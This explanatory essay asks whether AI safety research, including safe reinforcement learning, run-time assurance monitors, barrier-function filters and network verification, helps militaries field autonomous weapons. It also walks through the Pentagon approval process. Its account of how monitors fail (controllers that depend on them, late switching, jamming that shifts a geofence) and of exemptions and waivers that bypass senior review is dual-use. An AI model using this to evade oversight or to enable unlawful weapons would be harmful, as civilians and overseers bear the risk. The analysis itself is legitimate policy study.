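# Safety research and the fielding of autonomous weapons: does it speed them up, and how should it be governed?

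## What does it mean for safety research to help field an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Many recent designs rely on machine learning, in which engineers train the software on examples, or by trial and reward, instead of writing a rule for every situation. Such software can fail in conditions its makers did not foresee, and AI safety researchers study how to prevent that. Some devise safety techniques, which keep a system within stated limits or lower its rate of failure. Others work on assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave as required in stated conditions. Much of this work serves civilian machines such as cars and robots, but a military that wants to hand a decision to a machine faces the same problem and may hold back until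 someone solves it. Safety research might therefore help armed forces field autonomous weapons, that is, supply them to operational units.

### Autonomous weapons and piloted drones

The definition above is used by the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since late 2025. It comes from the department's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Other governments and campaigners use other definitions and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, international forums have agreed on none.

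The American directive classifies a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A soldier who marks a particular formation of tanks and sends a drone after it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone steers itself all the way in. If the soldier sends the drone to look for any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a target selected by an operator.

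Russia's V2U, a present-day example, is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then flies into it. Russian forces have used it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence, which took recovered drones apart, believes that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with images stored on board, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone also carries a small computer made for running AI models. The agency said the V2U has an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

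That claim comes from one side in a war, and analysts differ on how autonomous the drone is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, puts the V2U closest to full autonomy but says no country has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The paper's standard is stricter than the Pentagon's, because it requires a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route and decides how to strike. A drone can fall short of that and still meet the Pentagon directive's definition.

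A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, depends on a person on the ground who flies it over a radio link, watches its video and decides what it hits. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who orders the attack. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most such drones drift off course or crash. Much of the military appeal of autonomy is that jamming the link doesn't stop a drone that doesn't need it.

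The two kinds of weapon can sometimes use the same hardware. The American company Anduril sells drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets by themselves. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A force that owns such a drone could in principle turn it into an autonomous weapon by changing its software and orders.

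### Three meanings of "safe"

People who argue about safe autonomous weapons often mean different things by "safe". An engineer or a soldier may mean that the weapon does not crash, explode at the wrong moment or hit its own side. The Pentagon's safety rules for weapons are about such mishaps: unintended death or injury, and damaged or lost equipment. In a June 2026 letter, US senator Ruben Gallego raised the same concern when he asked how an updated directive would prevent "friendly fire incidents against U.S. servicemembers" (Gallego (2026)).

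A commander may instead use "safe" to mean that the weapon does what its user intends. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to break off or get further instructions from the operator. A drone that flies perfectly but strays into the next valley and destroys a different convoy fails this standard, and so does one that never attacks anything. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

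Most of the public, and most critics of these weapons, take "safe" to mean that the machine does not harm people it should not harm, above all civilians, but also soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. They judge this by law and morality, not by the intentions of whoever launched the weapon. The directive combines this standard with the commander's intent. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Before development starts, officials must also verify that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". Obedience and the protection of civilians mostly coincide when the commander is careful and law-abiding, but a more obedient weapon also carries out a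 reckless commander's bad orders more reliably.

They can also differ through honest error. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* observes that software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look distinctive on a battlefield, but that both armies in Ukraine do much of their travel in civilian vehicles. Software could label every van correctly and still be unable to tell which ones carry soldiers.

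A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 shows how a technique could prevent mishaps without protecting civilians. A small drone was heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. The Ukrainian military says that AI chose the drone's final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian summary of a *New York Times* investigation. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreck. This is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that it chose this target.

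Suppose the drone had carried a collision-avoidance monitor, a program that checks each steering command and overrides any that would lead into an obstacle other than the target. The drone might well have cleared the wall and flown on to the petrol station, with its explosive intact, towards whoever was filling up a car. An engineer could truthfully report that the monitor had lowered the drone's crash rate. But the monitor has no information about who is at the target, and it could increase the number of civilians killed by helping more drones reach the target.

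### The enabling claim

The argument that safety research helps to field autonomous weapons is a chain of four links:

1. Research yields a safety technique, or a method of assurance, that works.
2. The technique removes an objection to fielding a weapon, or meets a requirement for fielding it.
3. A military fields the weapon sooner, or more widely, than it would otherwise have done.
4. The earlier or wider fielding changes the amount of harm.

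American policy sets conditions on autonomous weapons but does not ban them, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for an operator who approves each target. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that if the department needs to field autonomous weapons, the policy should ensure that "it can do so safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". Safety research could plausibly help field a weapon under this policy because it can supply evidence that the weapon meets the conditions, whereas no amount of safety evidence would make a banned weapon permissible.

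Still, each link can fail. A technique may work only in the laboratory. Learned software is often brittle, meaning its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those of its training, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe, which then does badly in the tropics. A sound technique can also make no difference, if engineers working on delivery robots would have produced it a few months later anyway.

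Safety research can remove some objections to autonomous weapons but not others. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was because today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He added that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. Better safety research could completely resolve that objection. It could not resolve all the concerns of the roughly 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that, by the Congressional Research Service's count, want a pre-emptive ban. A lower failure rate would help with their concern about operational risk, but it would not settle who is accountable for a killing when no person chose the victim.

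Even if an objection to a weapon falls away, a military may still not field it, because it lacks the money, factories or trained crews, or because its commanders prefer to make the decision themselves. Removing the objection helps field the weapon only if it was the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome. Officials can sincerely complain about a real obstacle that isn't the binding one. The Pentagon's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so using learning software to fly the X-62A, an experimental US Air Force jet, does not count as fielding.

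The last link in the enabling claim, between fielding the weapon and harm to bystanders, is the only one whose direction is uncertain as well as its strength. A technique might halve the number of bystanders killed in each attack but triple the number of attacks by making commanders more willing to use the weapon. Total bystander deaths would then rise by half. Or the autonomous weapon might replace artillery that would have killed more people. In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Someone who accepts that argument can believe the rest of the enabling claim and still welcome the result.

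### The rival claim

Many people dispute the third link in the chain. They say armed forces field the weapons they want when a war or a competitor gives them reason to, whether or not anybody has shown that the weapons are safe. American officials have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do so. The CSIS paper, which favors moving faster, makes the same point, arguing that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

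On this view, safety research has little effect on when a weapon is fielded but a large effect on how it behaves. If a researcher withholds a technique, the army still fields the weapon, but in a version that more often mistakes a bus for a troop carrier or attacks its own side. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom is at the US Army War College, want some military uses of AI banned outright. But they also point out that armed forces have already deployed AI-enabled weapons in several countries without binding standards for testing them, and they call on AI researchers to help set such standards.

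Both claims could be true, each of different armed forces or different techniques. For example, a military that demands proof before it fields a weapon may respond to safety research differently from one fighting a desperate war. The disagreement is over what a given military would have fielded, and when, if the research had not existed.

If the claim that safety research helps field autonomous weapons is even partly right, someone has to decide whether that research needs its own rules. They can draw on experience with two existing sets of rules. Governments that oversee dangerous biology have tried to identify well-intentioned research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. States also use export control law to keep military technology from rivals, and the people who write that law have had to decide whether a published scientific result counts as such technology.

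## How do safe reinforcement learning and run-time assurance work?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. At each step the program receives a description of its situation (the state) and outputs an action. A simulator then returns a new state and a number, the reward, which is higher when the action helped with the task. Over thousands or millions of simulated attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the program's policy, its rule for turning states into actions, to collect more reward. This policy is usually a neural network. The method suits tasks that are easier to score than to program, such as flying in formation. But as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee of how the resulting controller will behave.

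Engineers have two main ways to keep such a controller within limits. Safe reinforcement learning changes the training so that the policy itself breaks stated limits less often. Run-time assurance adds a separate monitor that checks the controller's commands during operation and overrides those that would break a limit. Engineers can combine the two, for example by running the monitor during training.

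### Putting limits into the training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can discourage an accident only by subtracting something from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the policy crashes whenever crashing pays. If it is too large, the policy may never leave the ground. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps the accidents in a separate account. The designer defines a cost, which might be 1 whenever the vehicle enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit d on it. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

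maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E means the average over all the ways an attempt could turn out. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The usual way to solve the problem is with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which works like a price on violations. If J_R stands for the expected reward and J_C for the expected cost, the algorithm maximises

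J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes. After each batch of simulated attempts it raises λ if the cost came out above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost came out below. Then it improves the policy at the new price. The designer has to choose only the limit, because the training finds the penalty that enforces it.

The limit applies to an average, however, so single violations remain possible. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that it is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, show what can go wrong with a simple example. A planner faces two equally common situations, A and B, and has three options in each:

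| Option | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Call it off | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the planner may break a limit in at most 5% of missions on average. The best choice is then to use the cautious plan everywhere, which earns an average reward of 0.8 and has a violation rate of exactly 5%. But all the violations happen in situation B, so a crew flying in B faces a 10% chance of one, twice the permitted rate. If the 5% cap has to hold in each situation separately, the planner must call off every mission in B, and the average reward drops to 0.55.

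Bagci and colleagues, of Istanbul Technical University and Stanford, then tested the difference in a commercial wargame simulator. Their policies planned air strikes, choosing the routes, weapons, timing of attacks on air defences and conditions for turning back. A mission broke the limits if a crewed aircraft was lost, or if any aircraft returned with less than 15% of its fuel or entered closed airspace. They trained each method three times, on 8,000 simulated missions per run, and tested the trained policies in five scenarios.

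Policies trained on reward alone broke a limit in 44% of test missions, mostly by flying through closed airspace, which the reward did not account for and which offered slightly better routes. Policies trained to keep the average violation rate at 5% did far better overall, but some had the weakness in the example. One broke the limits in 3.4% of its test missions across all five scenarios, which was within budget, but all of those violations occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. Another had a rate of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario.

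The researchers' own method allows only plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough. It stayed within 5% in every scenario, partly because in four of the fifteen combinations of scenario and training run it recommended a plan that did not send the strike aircraft in. Other policies had found safe and effective plans for the same scenarios. The method missed them partly because showing with 95% confidence that a plan fails at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a failure, and a program that backs away after each failure may never collect them. Since a program that always calls off the mission has a perfect safety record, a safety figure for a weapon means little unless the developer also reports how often the weapon completed its mission.

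Other researchers try to train networks to stay within a limit at every moment. For example, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition that must hold at each time step, which is closer to what most people mean by a safety limit. But a trained network can still output a bad command in a state unlike any in its training, so engineers also check each command.

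### Shields and backup controllers

The simplest check is a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the policy picks one, or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Bagci and colleagues did this for closed airspace. They could compute before take-off which of the strike aircraft's routes crossed it, so they deleted those routes from one version of their planner. That version never entered closed airspace in 6,000 test missions, but it lost more aircraft than the version without the deletions, because a shield protects only against the hazards its designers specified.

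A shield for a moving vehicle must block actions that would make an accident unavoidable later, as well as those that would cause one immediately. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. A proper shield therefore allows an action only if it leads to a state from which the vehicle can still stay safe. Working out which states qualify requires a model of the vehicle and can take a lot of computing, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues note in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

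The Simplex arrangement, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s, makes the problem more manageable by fixing the safe response in advance. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, does the task. A monitor watches the vehicle and, when necessary, hands control to a trusted backup controller that does something simple and safe. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they can treat the untrusted controller as a black box.

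Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a civilian drone with six rotors that had to stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. They treated its autopilot as a black box and used a monitor to trigger a backup, which cut the motors and opened a parachute. The backup is safe but ends the flight, so the monitor must not trigger it needlessly. They tuned the monitor with reinforcement learning, setting a large penalty for leaving the geofence and a smaller one for opening the parachute. They kept the monitor to a simple weighted sum of measurements such as speed, wind and distance to the fence, so that people could check it.

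### A worked example: braking before a boundary

Consider a ground vehicle moving at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

A Simplex monitor can leave the learned controller in full control until the vehicle is 40 m plus a margin from the line, and then brake fully. With a 5 m margin, it takes over at 45 m and the vehicle stops 5 m short of the line. The monitor needs no information about how the learned controller works or what it was about to do.

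The monitor should switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. In the example, those are the states in which at least the stopping distance remains. A monitor that only predicts whether the vehicle is about to cross the boundary switches too late. If it looks one second ahead, it raises no alarm until the vehicle is 20 m from the boundary, half the distance it needs to stop. Miller and colleagues show that this mistake is common in practice. Many designs switch when they predict a violation, but by then inertia and delay may already have made it inevitable.

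If the road is wet and the true braking rate is 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. The monitor still takes over at 45 m, so the vehicle crosses the boundary at about 6 m/s and stops 5 m beyond it. The software worked as designed, and the proof that it keeps the vehicle inside the boundary is still valid for a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², but the guarantee applies to the real vehicle only if the model is accurate.

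With a larger margin of 10 m, the vehicle would just stop in time on the wet road. But if the brakes also take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 10 m before it begins to slow, and it overruns again. Engineers can add margin for each such possibility, but every extra metre keeps the vehicle further from places where it may need to work.

Miller and colleagues tried to keep the untrusted controller in charge for longer in simulations of vehicles that follow a leader, including an aircraft that had to avoid both its leader and obstacles. They trained a network to decide when to switch controllers, rewarding it for using the untrusted one and penalising a collision so heavily that no later reward could make up for it. In most scenarios their monitor used the untrusted controller for more of the time than conventional look-ahead monitors did, often by more than 50%. It also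 avoided every collision, while the conventional monitors allowed some. The researchers proved that the best possible policy under their penalty is safe whenever a safe policy exists. Ordinary training may not find that policy, so they also relied on tests as evidence of safety, keeping only the networks that had stayed safe.

### Control barrier functions: the smallest change to the command

A Simplex monitor either leaves the controller alone or takes over completely. Many engineers prefer a filter that adjusts each command just enough to keep the vehicle safe. Such filters usually rely on a control barrier function, a formula h that measures the vehicle's safety margin. h is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. For the braking vehicle, h can be the distance to the boundary minus the stopping distance.

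The filter requires that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the reserve changes and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. While the reserve is large, the condition lets it shrink quickly. As it runs down, it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A vehicle that starts on the safe side and always meets the condition therefore never crosses over.

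At every moment the filter takes the command that the learned controller wants, u_des, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

It picks the permitted command u closest to the controller's original command. If the original command is permitted, it goes through unchanged.

In the braking example, the simplest choice is α(h) = h, with time in seconds. At 20 m/s and 80 m from the boundary, the reserve is 40 m, and the filter permits any acceleration up to 5 m/s². At 60 m the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake fully. If the learned controller commands a constant speed at 50 m, the filter replaces that command with braking at 2.5 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. The vehicle slows gradually, without the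 sudden stop that a Simplex monitor would trigger. But the filter uses the same assumed braking rate as the monitor, so it can fail in the same way on a wet road.

When a filter has to enforce several limits at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a small satellite that had to avoid pointing its instruments in forbidden directions, keep its battery charged, avoid overheating and turn towards a ground station at set times. The filter could relax some limits, at a very high penalty, when it could not meet all of them. Someone has to decide beforehand which limits can be relaxed. In a weapon, the choice might be between hitting a friendly aircraft and leaving the area where the commander authorised an attack.

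### Training with the monitor switched on

If a monitor will protect the vehicle in operation, it seems natural to use it in training too, especially on real hardware. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested how this affects the controller. An ablation study removes or swaps one component of a system at a time to find out what each contributes. The researchers, from Vanderbilt University, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research institute Parallax, trained 880 controllers. They varied the type of monitor, the training algorithm and what the controller learned from an override, and repeated each of 88 combinations with ten random starting points.

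The tasks were simple: balancing a pendulum, and docking one spacecraft with another in two and three dimensions without going too fast. Some controllers trained without a monitor. Of those that trained with one, some received no signal when it intervened, and others lost some reward each time. The researchers then tested every controller with the monitor on and off.

They wanted to know whether controllers come to depend on the monitor, and their answer was "sometimes". The pendulum controllers mostly did not. The docking results below are for one common training algorithm, PPO, and a monitor that simulates the backup controller to see whether it could still recover:

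| Docking task | Penalty for triggering the monitor | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The controllers in the first row look excellent until the monitor is switched off. They had learned to fly while it prevented their worst mistakes. Whether a controller came to depend on the monitor was partly luck, since controllers that differed only in their random starting point turned out differently. Penalising overrides made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

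The best approach overall was to train without a monitor and penalise violations. If the vehicle had to stay safe during training, a monitor with a penalty for triggering it worked best. Simplex monitors that used a safe region computed in advance worked better than filters, probably because they intervened only at the last moment and left the controller more freedom to explore. Teaching the controller to copy the monitor's corrections worked badly. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests with PPO, controllers trained this way never docked. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a well-designed reward generally matters more than safe exploration.

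These were small networks on three simulated tasks with perfect information about the vehicle's position and speed, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real aircraft. The controller's dependence on the monitor matters more for weapons. Test results with the monitor on are evidence about the whole system, but may be almost no evidence about the controller alone. If a unit disabled a weapon's geofence to give it more freedom, the weapon might also fly much worse.

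Hamilton and colleagues also found reason to doubt published results in this field. When they tried to reproduce earlier comparisons, they found that some researchers had given the safe methods easier starting conditions or tuned them more carefully than the ordinary methods. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Four years later, Bagci and colleagues gave every method the same number of training missions and reported every run, but they trained each method only three times.

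### Verifying the network itself

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the learned controller is safe, so that it needs no monitor. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verification tools, points out that testing alone cannot provide that proof. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that assuring the safety of an autonomous control system by traditional means might take hundreds of billions of hours of tests.

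The alternative is to calculate which states the vehicle could reach. A verification program starts with every state the vehicle might begin in, computes a region certain to contain every state it could reach one step later, and repeats this for each following step. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. Exact regions are too hard to compute, so the computed regions are always somewhat too large, and a safe controller can fail the check. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system is safe.

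The excess also builds up from step to step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery controller, notes that this limits such programs to finite periods. They might prove that a drone avoids a collision for the next ten seconds but not for the whole flight. One way round this is to prove that a set of rules keeps an aircraft safe indefinitely, then check that the network always obeys the rules. Researchers have done this on test problems in airborne collision avoidance. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller together with a mathematical certificate of its behaviour, so that the controller is easier to verify.

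Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that fail verification. Their method works backwards from the predicted accident to the last point at which a different action would have prevented it, then changes the controller's action only there. It repaired unsafe controllers on three standard problems: following another car, docking a spacecraft and steering a car in two dimensions. The method works for a particular type of controller, which divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each.

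Scaling to larger systems is still the main difficulty. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improve on earlier methods in *Closing the Loop*, but they write that scalability "remains the central obstacle" and that the best programs cannot yet handle the networks and physics of real autonomous vehicles. Kushwaha and Biron reach a similar conclusion about safe reinforcement learning with barrier functions. They write that the main obstacle is extending it to systems with many variables, or with sensors that reveal only part of the situation.

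Run-time assurance appeals to people who want to field learning machines because the network can be as large and opaque as its designers like, provided that the monitor and the backup are simple enough to check. Miller and colleagues describe the approach as a key enabler of autonomy in safety-critical aerospace systems and count more than 200 papers on it between 2020 and 2023. The approach is also public knowledge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Lagrangian methods, shields and barrier functions in a single chapter, with civilian drones among its examples.

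### What the guarantee covers

A run-time guarantee is always conditional. The vehicle is guaranteed to stay within certain limits if it responds as the model predicts, its sensors are accurate to within the margin and the backup works. Hobbs and colleagues listed such conditions in a safety analysis for a proposed flight test, in which a neural network would fly an uncrewed wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft while a barrier-function filter prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside a geofence. The test would take place in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic nearby except a camera plane, and the lead aircraft would fly a planned manoeuvre. A safety pilot would sit in the "uncrewed" wingman, ready to take over, and the test aircraft had a further safety system.

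In war, few of these conditions hold. Leaders manoeuvre unpredictably, battle damage changes how an aircraft turns, and an enemy may feed it false information. If jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its position by 200 m, the geofence shifts by 200 m too, and the filter will keep the drone inside the wrong area. Run-time assurance is still useful, because a drone with a monitor that works in most conditions is safer to fly near than one without. But the mathematical proof applies on the battlefield only if tests or other evidence show that its assumptions hold there.

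The guarantee also covers only the limits that someone wrote down. The mathematics is the same whether the limit is the edge of a pavement, the minimum distance between a wingman and its leader, or the edge of a zone in which a commander has authorised attacks. An engineer who improves the filter for a delivery robot therefore improves it for a weapon too. A better filter could help the weapon meet the Pentagon's requirement that an attack stay within the area the commander intended. It could also protect a hospital, if someone entered the hospital's coordinates as a forbidden area.

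Like the collision-avoidance monitor imagined for the Zaporizhzhia drone, the filter cannot determine whether a target is lawful. A barrier function needs a quantity that the machine can measure or calculate, such as distance or speed, and that reliably separates what is permitted from what is forbidden, and lawfulness is not such a quantity. A designer could feed the filter the output of an image-recognition network, but the filter would then be only as reliable as that network. Bagci and colleagues' strike planner is typical. Its limits covered aircrew safety, fuel reserves and closed airspace, its reward counted the targets destroyed, and the planner had no term for people on the ground.

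## Where does safety evidence enter the decision to field a weapon?

An American weapon must pass several checks before it reaches operational units, and missing safety evidence can delay it at each one. A drone would count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if it searched an area for one model of tank and attacked any it recognised without its operator approving each attack.

### From prototype to approval

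Before the drone can fly, an airworthiness authority must accept that it is fit to fly, and the test range's safety staff must accept that it won't leave the range or fall on anyone. Both checks also apply to ordinary aircraft and come under rules other than Directive 3000.09. Run-time assurance can help a great deal here. A verified geofence is evidence that the drone will stay over the range whatever its neural network commands, and the conditions under which the proof holds are much more likely to be met on a test range than on a battlefield. Makers who lack such evidence may still get permission by taking other precautions, such as the safety pilot in the wingman test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed.

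The drone then faces the directive's senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development usually starts after a review of the preliminary design. Before it starts, the Department of Defense requires approval from its under secretary for policy, its under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. They must verify, among other things, that the design makes failures rare and limits their consequences, and that the developer has a plan for testing. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. At this stage the officials have little to examine except the design and the plans. Simulations and proofs can influence their decision a lot, because engineers can produce them before the hardware is ready.

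During development, engineers check that the drone meets its specification (verification) and that the specification fits the real task (validation). The mathematical methods described earlier help mostly with verification. They might show that a filter keeps the drone inside its assigned area, but not that an area limit and a tank-recognition network are enough on a battlefield where the enemy hides tanks under nets and sets out decoys.

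That takes operational testing, in which the weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The directive also has testers look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met them.

The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon's algorithms quickly, and that they test each later change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. For a drone that its makers retrain every few weeks, this could mean almost continuous testing. Run-time assurance reduces this work, because if engineers retrain the network but leave the monitor and the backup controller alone, their earlier checks of those two parts may still hold. They must still test the whole system,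 since the retrained network may trigger the monitor more often than the old one did.

Before a weapon is fielded, lawyers must complete a full review of it under domestic and international law, especially the law of war. That law forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target. A lawyer reviewing the tank drone would therefore need test results showing how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out such reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

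The second senior review comes last, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. Plans were enough for the first review, but now the officials have to verify that tests assessed the drone's reliability "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions", that its makers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor it in service for changes that could cause failures. Approval covers only the use they considered. If a commander later wants to use the drone against lorries, or in a very different environment, it may need both reviews again.

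### How much evidence is enough?

The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and that it is "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". It does not set a maximum failure rate. Under the glossary, a weapon cannot meet the standard "by never engaging targets", so a planner that simply calls off risky strikes would do little to help meet it.

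Officials therefore decide how much evidence is enough, although the directive tells them to ask for more when an unintended attack would do more harm. Better safety research gives a developer stronger evidence to show them, but it can also lead them to expect more. For example, the directive requires the Pentagon to use the "best-available" methods to test software changes made after initial operational testing. A new verification tool might help one weapon gain approval but expose a fault in another that would previously have passed.

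The directive also requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person need not control the weapon by hand. It can be enough for someone to assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then acts by itself.

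Under that reading, safety evidence can help meet the human-judgment requirement as well as the testing requirement. To make an informed decision to launch the tank drone, a commander needs to know how it behaves in a given valley and how often it goes wrong. Such evidence does not satisfy people who object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however predictable the machine is. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

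### Ways round the senior review

Many weapons don't need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant to act autonomously. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and drones against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. All of these weapons still need testing and legal review.

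Of the exemptions, the one for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for the enabling claim. If the makers of the tank drone removed its autonomous mode and had an operator confirm each tank, the drone would no longer need the three officials' approval. A force that owns a drone such as Anduril's Altius has already paid for the hardware and most of the software that an autonomous version would need. If its commanders want the autonomous mode, approval may be the main thing they lack, so safety evidence is more likely to be the binding constraint for such a drone than for one that has not been built.

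Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across the armed forces and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. A British program that only recommends targets could need high-level approval because of the harm a bad recommendation might do. In the United States, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review however risky its software is.

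The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the American review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. A gap in the evidence presented to the senior officials therefore need not stop a weapon from being fielded in wartime, when commanders are likely to want it most.

### A presidential order for safety research

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. As published by the White House, it requires that all the AI they adopt be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each word:

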